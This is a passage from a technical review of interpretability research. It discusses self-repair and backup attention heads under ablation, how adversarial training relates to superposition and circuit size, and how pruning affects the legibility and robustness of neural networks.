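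Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.19 without any other part of the network taking over the head's function. In their measurements, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide.

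Self-repair also occurs because some neurons partly cancel the output of earlier heads. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the experimenter records 0.7x of repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often compensated for a tenth or more of one head's effect. But the neurons responsible change with the text. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the words tested, so a list of repairers made for one prompt may not apply to another.

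Several heads may also be able to do the same job. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text, so these heads act as backups only in certain sentences. They began copying names in those sentences too when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Possibly the stream carries a signal that a name is needed, and the first head to supply the name also cancels the signal. Heads with more basic jobs, such as identifying the previous word, did not seem to have others that could take over.

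In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They varied these neurons' signal λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), instead of deleting the neurons, and measured how much each later part of the model contributed to the right answer.

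The measured contributions of later parts of the model followed a straight line, E = c + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when the signal is gone. A backup that switches on in an emergency would contribute nothing new until the signal fell below some level. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If c is 0.5 and γ is −1, for example, the part contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. Comparing only those two states would suggest that a backup had switched on, although the same linear rule gives both values.

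This helps legibility, since two numbers describe each part's response. The team could also partly predict the strength of the response from the model's weights, without removing anything. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's name-mover circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope. In the four larger models, however, they chose parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other parts may respond differently.

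Cancellation between parts is also common when nothing is damaged. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse some of what the previous layer added. They suggest this may be one reason people's descriptions of sparse autoencoder features often fit badly, since a feature found at one layer may be gone at the next. This pattern cannot explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, which does not show it.

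### Removing heads together

The name movers also show how badly ablating one part alone can understate its contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing the name movers and their backups separately and together. On the paper's prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
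|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing one backup head from the intact model reduces performance by about 0.05 on average. Once the name movers are gone, removing the same head reduces it by about 0.10. Even this understates the head's contribution, because the other seven backups are still there. Removing all eight after the name movers reduces performance by a further 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, or about 0.13 per head, which is about two and a half times the single-ablation estimate.

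Joint removal does not explain everything either. After losing all eleven heads, the model still has about half of its margin. Gong and colleagues also measured direct effects before and after removing the name movers, and these figures indicate where the compensation came from:

| Heads | Direct effect, intact | Direct effect without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
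| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

Roughly half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented backup group. Some of it probably arose because heads that had counteracted the name movers did so less once the name movers were ablated.

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important once others are gone. Their procedure has four steps:

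1. Remove each head in turn from the intact model and measure how far the output changes.
2. Remove the known heads, here the three name movers, all at once.
3. Remove each remaining head in turn from the damaged model and measure the change again.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

Scores taken from the intact model can provably miss a perfect backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)a, where q is 1 if the main part works and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the backup's activity. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of a, so the backup could match an idle part in its activity, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it. When q is 0, the output equals a. The proof covers only measurements taken while the main part works, and someone who traced the model's connections could still see that the backup was connected.

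In GPT-2 Small, the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. Four of the eight backups are in its top eight, and six are in its top twenty. When the method started from three wrong heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. So the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

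Ranking the heads takes modest compute. For 141 heads, it requires 283 runs through the test prompts, about twice as many as single ablation and far fewer than the 487,344 sets of three in the k-of-n calculation. The ranking took six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads.

But the experimenter must already know which heads to remove, and only the name-mover circuit has a documented list of backups. In tests on other mechanisms, the scores agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, removing the chosen heads along with the main heads did more harm than removing random ones with them. But a method using gradients from the intact model did about as well on average, so the advantage seen in GPT-2 Small may not be general.

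The backups' response was also gradual. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases fit Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines better than they fit a dormant reserve that switches on.

Other studies use joint ablation in simpler ways. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies language models' tendency to agree with their users, removed heads in pairs and found one group of three that could substitute for one another and another group that worked together. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) built up a set one head at a time, always adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. This method can identify heads that look unimportant when removed alone, but because it starts from the 30 heads with the largest individual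 effects, it could miss a backup that does almost nothing in the intact model.

### Larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that self-repair on the name task decreased with model size. If it had increased, ablation would be less useful on the models people most want to understand. They compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct effect. They then repeated the test with the main compensating heads frozen at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond.

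| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Loss at the output | Loss with compensating heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models ended up with slightly larger margins than before the damage, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about a third of the loss. One reason is that the smallest model has heads that normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the right answer, and they subtract less when the answer is weaker. The corresponding heads in the largest model normally subtract only 0.2, so they can make up little of the loss by subtracting less.

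On this task, then, the larger models are less robust to damage, and single ablation shows more accurately what their heads do. But the remaining backup is spread across more heads. One head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response from other heads in the 1-billion-parameter model, while reaching that share took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the larger models, an investigator would find it easier to see that the removed heads matter but harder to list everything that compensates for them.

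Freezing the compensating heads can also correct ablation results. In four of the six models, the loss with these heads frozen was within about 20% of the direct effect removed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss was twice the direct effect, so the correction is not always reliable. The results come from a single task, and the trend might not continue in much larger models.

### Robust in most places, fragile in a few

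A network can tolerate the loss of thousands of ordinary parts and still have a single point of failure. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found with linear probes that random subsets of the neurons in a ResNet50 layer can stand in for the whole layer on some tasks. Yet in 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that deleting one particular weight out of billions, which they called a "super weight", can leave a language model unable to produce sensible text.

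The same unevenness appears among larger parts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could still do the name task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a translation model in which removing any one of 17 of the 48 heads did substantial harm. Some heads with easily readable patterns were dispensable, while some with confusing patterns were critical. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of gene activity in single cells. The heads that best matched known gene regulation mattered less than random heads, although removing 20 random heads also did little harm.

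Some behaviours may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After each circuit was removed, the same search found no other compact circuit that could make this distinction. A search for compact circuits would miss a backup spread thinly over many parts, but the result counts against the idea that models always have a spare mechanism.

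Super weights complicate the argument from necessity, according to which ablation should be most informative where there is no backup. When ablating one makes the whole model fail, the experimenter learns only that the weight is essential, as with the yeast gene IPA1.

### Whether backup makes a network unreadable

The name-mover circuit is robust to the loss of its most important heads, and people can still say what most of its parts do. Redundancy hid the backup heads from single ablation, but Wang and colleagues worked out their roles by looking at which words they read from and what they copied. Gong and colleagues found that measuring how strongly each head reads from the right name, with nothing removed, identifies the backups as well as their own method does. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers are also likely to be backups.

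Self-repair also doesn't usually hide the main parts. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit needs to know only whether a part is important, not exactly how important. Since a few parts matter far more than the rest and repair is usually incomplete, the right parts often still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. The exceptions are parts of borderline importance and parts whose loss is completely repaired.

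For backups of this kind, robustness therefore means extra work for the investigator. This can be as little as doubling the number of runs if the main parts are known. Otherwise, the investigator may have to alternate between finding parts and removing them. Each removal takes the network further from the states it was in during training, so some of the "repair" seen in a heavily damaged network may be unrelated to how the intact one works.

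Compensation is a harder problem when it has no stable location. If different neurons respond on different prompts, or dozens of heads each respond slightly, the description is still very long even after researchers find them all. The half of the margin that survives the loss of eleven heads in GPT-2 Small may be an example. But many small contributions can make a network hard to describe whether or not they protect it. To show that robustness is the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models to tolerate different amounts of damage and compare how well people could explain them. Of the evidence here, batch normalisation comes closest to such a test, but it also changed many other things.

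Backup matters more when someone claims to have removed a behaviour. If an engineer deleted the three name movers to stop GPT-2 Small from copying names, they would have removed the right heads, but the model would still copy names. Gong and colleagues warn that self-repair can lead to such false claims. An auditor can catch this false claim by running the model again, without understanding the backups. But if the behaviour returned only on rare inputs, the auditor would need to know which other parts of the model could produce it.

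## Adversarial training and the size of a network's mechanisms

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend networks against attacks, but it often seems to make them easier to understand. Vassilev's NIST slides, however, list explainability and adversarial robustness among the attributes that nobody can maximise together, which suggests a trade-off. Most of the recent evidence concerns how many features a network represents and how large its circuits are. These two measures of legibility sometimes give conflicting results, and neither shows how well a network would work if it lost some of its parts.

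### Human-like gradients and non-robust features

Three papers from 2019, by overlapping teams, started this line of research. An image classifier's gradient can be drawn as a map of how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score for a class. In an ordinary classifier, this map looks like noise. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained classifiers it follows shapes that people recognise, but that these classifiers were less accurate on ordinary images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that these classifiers' internal representations were also closer to what people see in a picture.

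Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed as an explanation that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the right label on ordinary images but that a small alteration can reverse. To test this, they slightly altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then relabelled them to match the mistake. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary images surprisingly well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats, even though people cannot see them.

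If so, some of a classifier's features are hard to name because people do not perceive them, even if the network is neatly organised. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on these features, which would explain both the more readable gradients and the loss of accuracy. But a gradient describes how the output responds to the input, and it can look sensible even when the mechanism behind it is large and tangled.

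### How overlapping features help an attacker

Superposition may connect attacks to a network's internal structure. Suppose a network reads the strength of one feature, x₀, along that feature's direction, and 99 other features each interfere at 0.1. The reading is then

r = x₀ + 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉₉)

On an ordinary input, few features are active. If three of the others have strength 1, they add 0.3 to the reading, and the network can learn to subtract about that much. An attacker can instead change all the features slightly at once. If the features did not overlap, an alteration of length 0.5 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) could move the reading by at most 0.5. With the overlap, the limit is

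0.5 × √(1² + 99 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.71

To reach it, the attacker raises x₀ by about 0.35 and every other feature by about 0.035. Each small change is harmless alone, but together they move the reading as much as the change in x₀ does. A hundred features would overlap roughly this much if they shared 50 dimensions evenly.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derives a general rule for attacking a simple classifier. The classifier turns an input x into activations h = Ex and scores each class c by how far h points along a direction w_c. The most effective small change for raising the score of class k relative to class j is proportional to Eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Each part of the input therefore changes according to how much its direction in activation space overlaps with w_k − w_j, so the attack can change features of unrelated classes.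 In one of the paper's image classifiers, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

### Evidence from small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as they represented more features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial errors in practice, because good explanations that did not involve it already existed.

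Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. To control the amount of superposition, they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. The experiment changed the data as well as the superposition, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have made the effect look smaller.

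They then tested the reverse direction by training similar networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. For data of the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than networks trained only on ordinary inputs. In one pair of networks they compared closely, features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how much.

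Stevinson and colleagues separated superposition from capacity more cleanly. Their networks had to compress the input into a few dimensions and then identify the class with the most evidence in the input. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Size of the compressed layer | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
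| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row as more classes share the same dimensions. In a separate test with one dimension for each class, none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

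The formula also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Two networks have the same best attack if their feature directions differ only by a rotation. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on data with independent features, the arrangement of feature directions varied between networks and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data strongly constrained which features appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

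### Evidence from image classifiers

The results for larger networks are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output to sort small photographs into ten classes. They measured accuracy on ordinary images, on images with blur, noise or weather effects (a test of condition robustness), and on attacked images.

| Width of the narrow layer | Ordinary images | Blur, noise and weather | Attacked images |
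|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The overlap between class directions predicted the structure of the attacks well in the narrowest layer (correlation 0.89) but hardly at all at width 10 (0.16). Yet accuracy under attack barely improved as the layer widened. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, but the figures also show that removing most of the overlap in this layer did little to stop attacks. Features may still have overlapped in earlier layers, or the attacks may have exploited some other weakness. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

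Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could also lower the reconstruction error, and nobody has tested for them.

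A second result fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. A strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more features because the attacked activations differ from those it was trained on.

These experiments changed robustness and then measured superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a full-sized network and then measure robustness. One way to try would be to train a network so that each unit has a single meaning, then test it with adversarial attacks.

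### Which features robust training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to pack in. He used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 units, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had shrunk almost to zero. Over a range of sparsity levels, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. The features they kept tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which interfere little because the network can set negative readings to zero.

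To find out which features were disappearing, Elimadi made 30 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2), and treated the weak ones as non-robust. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so it had room for all 100.

The design made this striking match likely. The attack's size was a tenth of the average length of the input, or roughly 1 with these values. That is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could erase or fake any weak feature while barely changing a strong one. Dropping the weak features was probably the best the network could do.

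Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features also help to predict a label, so they are more than weak signals. The toy network had no labels to predict, and Elimadi calls the definition an approximation. The experiment therefore gives a plausible mechanism but does not establish how much of the change in real classifiers it explains.

### When robust training adds features

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number with a measure that gives less weight to features a network hardly uses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated pᵢ, each feature's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

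F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

When networks had to distinguish two classes of image, adversarial training increased their effective number of features, at most roughly doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

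In a version of ResNet18 trained on small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the later layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the gain in the later layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding defensive features, whereas a network without it has to give up some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes and probably had less spare capacity. But the two teams also used different measures, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoders work. Some patterns remain unexplained, such as why, with three classes, mild adversarial training added features but stronger training removed them.

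The increases in the number of features count against the idea that robust networks are easier to understand simply because they represent less. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks that gain features may replace shortcuts people cannot interpret with richer features closer to human perception. Alternatively, only networks that lose features may become more legible. The team's measure counts features but does not show whether people can name them, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

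In the same study, dropout, which trains a network for damage robustness, reduced the effective number of features by up to half in small networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network that spreads each feature over several neurons has room for fewer features, which fits Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout favours redundancy. The two measures of legibility can therefore move in opposite directions, because a redundant network may have fewer features to explain but more neurons that each mix several features.

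### Circuit size in GPT-2 Small

A network with fewer features does not necessarily have a smaller mechanism, because the remaining features could interact in more complicated ways. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small. He continued the model's training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, once normally and six times with attacks of different strengths. A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and the attacks shifted these vectors slightly in ten steps. The main robust model was trained against shifts of up to a tenth of the vectors' average length.

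The attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.642 and the robust model's by only 0.362. On the name task about Mary and John, the ordinary model was right on 99.6% of prompts and the robust one on 99.4%, so the comparison meets the condition that both systems do the task about equally well.

The ordinary model had 1,612 candidate features, meaning sparse autoencoder features that were active at the relevant words in the prompts, and the robust model had 1,196. Accounting for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer took 343 features in the ordinary model and 276 in the robust model. Repeating the autoencoder training with other random starting values gave similar figures.

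To compare circuits, Elimadi used a gradient-based method to estimate the importance of each of the model's 32,491 edges, the connections between its attention heads and other parts. He kept the k most important edges and gave the rest the values they would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is then

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)) / (Y(normal) − Y(swapped))

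where Y is the right name's score minus the other name's. This F is unrelated to Bereska and colleagues' feature count. Suppose Y is 3 normally and −3 when every edge has its swapped value. A circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%. At 50% it would score 0, meaning that it could not tell the names apart, and at 70% it would have only 40% of the normal margin. For this reason, Elimadi does not treat anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for their name-mover circuit is not directly comparable, because they disabled the rest of the model in a different way.

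| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary model | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robust model needs more edges than the ordinary one to reach 70% faithfulness, 1,000 compared with 512. Both need 1,000 to reach 85%. Above that, the robust model needs fewer, with 1,000 compared with 4,000 at 90% and 2,000 compared with 16,000 at 95%.

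The answer depends on the threshold because the ordinary model's faithfulness hardly rises between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. With 1,000 edges the models are only four percentage points apart, but the 90% threshold falls between them. The ordinary model seems to get most of its margin from a fairly compact set of edges and the rest from thousands of minor ones. Some of the minor edges may belong to backup mechanisms like those involved in self-repair, but Elimadi's test for backups covered only circuits of 10 to 14 parts, which are far too small to show whether they do.

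The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes. A reported size of 4,000 means the true size is between 2,000 and 4,000. The ordinary model's circuit could be two to eight times as large as the robust model's at 90% faithfulness, and four to 16 times as large at 95%.

Faithfulness also falls from 0.97 to 0.92 when the robust model's circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges, presumably because some of the added edges push the output away from the right answer. If the test also required every larger circuit tried to stay above 0.95, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, which would shrink the robust model's advantage from eightfold to twofold.

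The evidence that adversarially trained models have smaller circuits is stronger than the evidence for how much smaller they are. All six adversarially trained models needed fewer edges than the ordinary one at both 90% and 95%, as did a robust model trained on a different collection of web text. However, Elimadi measured each circuit on a single set of 200 prompts and trained the ordinary model only once on each collection, so it is unclear how much circuit size varies by chance.

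The study also covers only one small model, one task on which the models performed equally well, and one type of attack. That attack shifts the numbers that represent words, which someone typing a prompt cannot do directly, so robustness to it may not extend to attacks that a user could carry out. A circuit of 1,000 edges is also still a lot to explain, and Elimadi measured its size without working out what its parts do.

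### Whether legibility from representing less is a free gain

The robust model's smaller circuits came with worse performance on another task. The model had to complete sentences such as "The strike lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. The score is the total probability the model gives to later years minus the total it gives to the rest. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and across the six robust models the score generally fell as resistance to the attack rose.

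The robust model also used fewer features on this task (360 vs. 563) and needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000 vs. 8,000). Elimadi does not count these differences as independent evidence, because a model that is worse at a task may have less of a mechanism to find.

Suppose a coin slot checks coins by weight, size and shine. Removing the shine sensor would make the slot simpler and stop people from fooling it with a polished washer. The slot would be just as accurate if shine added no information beyond weight and size, but it would reject more worn or bent coins if shine helped identify them. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that non-robust features are more like the second case, since a network can learn to classify ordinary images from them.

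Gorton and Lewis think that making a network more robust may unavoidably reduce its capacity. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one whose features do not overlap, so if robustness requires less superposition, the network loses some of that advantage. On this account, robustness and legibility both trade off against capacity rather than each other.

Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that a network might be able to become robust by being larger instead of giving up ability. But their wide networks became robust by adding features, which leaves more for an investigator to explain. A larger robust network might therefore keep its abilities but lose some of the gain in legibility.

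The drawbacks of choosing the robust version of GPT-2 Small also depend on what the model is for. Someone who needs it only for the name task loses almost nothing, and gets a smaller circuit to inspect if high faithfulness matters. As a general language model, the robust version is easier to analyse, but perhaps partly because it does less. An auditor might still prefer it if any lost abilities relied on patterns that no person could check.

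A fairer test would compare the robust model with an ordinary one that is equally good at both tasks. Researchers could vary the ordinary model's size or how long it is trained until it matched the robust model's scores on names and years. If the robust model still had smaller circuits, lost ability on these tasks could not explain the difference. Researchers could also adversarially train a larger model until it matched the ordinary GPT-2 Small on both tasks, and check whether its circuits were still smaller.

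## Pruning, sparsity and modularity in neural networks

Researchers use adversarial training to make a network more robust, then check whether it has become easier to understand. Researchers have also tried several ways to make networks more legible, but few of them then tested whether this made the networks less robust, and hardly anyone tested robustness to damage.

| Change to the network | Legibility | Damage robustness | Condition robustness | Adversarial robustness | Performance |
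|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Units no easier to name | Probably falls, but not tested directly | Falls or rises, depending on the method | Rises in some studies | Little change until most weights are gone |
| Training with few weights | Much smaller circuits | Indirect signs of a fall | Not measured | Not measured | Same ability needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Training for modules | More separate groups | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Small loss in small networks |
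| Making units respond to one class, in most layers | Units easier to name | Not measured | Falls | Rises | Falls if the pressure is strong |
| Giving units one meaning, in the last layer only | Units easier to name | Not measured | Rises | Not measured | Almost unchanged |

### Pruning and the clarity of units

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) considers whether pruning might make a network more legible by exposing a simpler mechanism, make it less legible by forcing it to represent several concepts in each unit, or make no difference.

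They pruned ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each round they deleted the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left. To find units with nameable roles, they compared the areas of a picture where a unit was most active with areas that people had labelled, for example as a dog or a striped surface. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two areas combined.

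Pruning did not change the number of interpretable units until accuracy began to fall, after the eighth round. It did change which units were interpretable and which concepts they matched. After the network had lost 89% of its weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those, or a little over half of the original group, still matched the same concept.

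This result counts against the redundancy view, but the test is limited. Frankle and Bau deleted connections but kept every unit, so there were as many units to explain as before. It should also be easier to trace how a unit gets its value when it has a sixth as many inputs, but they did not measure that.

### How much damage a network can take

Pruning a network without retraining it directly tests its robustness to damage. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, pruned small networks in this way after they had learned to tell apart two handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Even for 4 and 9, which look alike, most networks worked almost as well after losing 95% of their weights. A map of the pixels that most influenced one decision also looked much the same before and after pruning.

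Every hidden unit in the networks that Kumar checked remained active after this pruning. This is not very surprising, because a network with 24 hidden units has 18,840 weights, and 5% of them is still about 39 per unit. Many of the deleted weights probably did nothing, since pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in almost every picture. The network could lose those weights without having a backup for them.

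Tolerance of damage also depends on the task. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained networks with the same layout to tell apart two classes that looked either very different or very similar. Networks with the easier task better withstood pruning and random changes to their weights. When the team replaced every weight with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign, networks with the easier task still worked fairly well, but those with the harder one did little better than guessing. Whether 95% of a network's weights are dispensable therefore depends as much on the task as on the network.

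None of these studies compared how well a pruned network and the original withstood further damage. In Frankle and Bau's study, the full network could lose 83% of its weights without losing accuracy, but removing about 36% of the pruned network's remaining weights lowered its accuracy by about a percentage point. Pruning seems to have removed the spare capacity without making the units any easier to interpret. But the network was retrained after each round of pruning, so these figures measure how well smaller networks learn rather than how well a trained network withstands damage.

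### Which inputs pruning hurts

Average accuracy can hide what a pruned network has lost. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each of several pruning levels to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between networks.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than average |
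|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 of 1,000 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 of 1,000 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 of 1,000 |

They then looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test images, and even the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9%. A fifth had wrong or inadequate labels, so they were not a fair test of what the pruned networks had forgotten.

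Pruning also reduced condition robustness. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were less accurate than unpruned ones on photographs altered by noise, blur or weather effects. The relative loss in accuracy ranged from 7.7% for changes in brightness to 40.1% for speckled noise, compared with about 5% on ordinary photographs. Hooker and colleagues conclude that much of a network's excess capacity helps it deal with unusual inputs.

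Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, showed that this loss depends on how the pruning is done. They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller one that could match the whole network's accuracy if it were trained alone. The team trained 750 pruned networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, using six methods of three types:

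- Traditional pruning deletes weights during or after training and keeps the trained values of the rest. It reduced accuracy on corrupted images, especially when few weights were left.
- Rewinding returns the network to an earlier stage of its training after each round of pruning and trains it again. It moderately improved accuracy on corrupted images, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly.
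- Pruning at initialisation never trains the weights at all. It searches a random network for a subset of weights that already does the task. It gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

The two papers agree where they overlap, since Hooker and colleagues used a traditional method. Frankle and Bau used rewinding, and together the studies suggest that a network pruned this way has units about as easy to name as before and is slightly more robust to corrupted images. But no study has measured both properties in the same network, and Diffenderfer and colleagues could not explain why only some methods improved robustness.

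Their best result came from combining six pruned networks. Three were trained on photographs with added noise and three on photographs altered in several other ways. A program compared incoming images with both sets of training data and used only the three networks trained on the more similar set. The combination classified 92.75% of corrupted images correctly. It copes with more conditions than a single network but takes longer to explain because it contains six.

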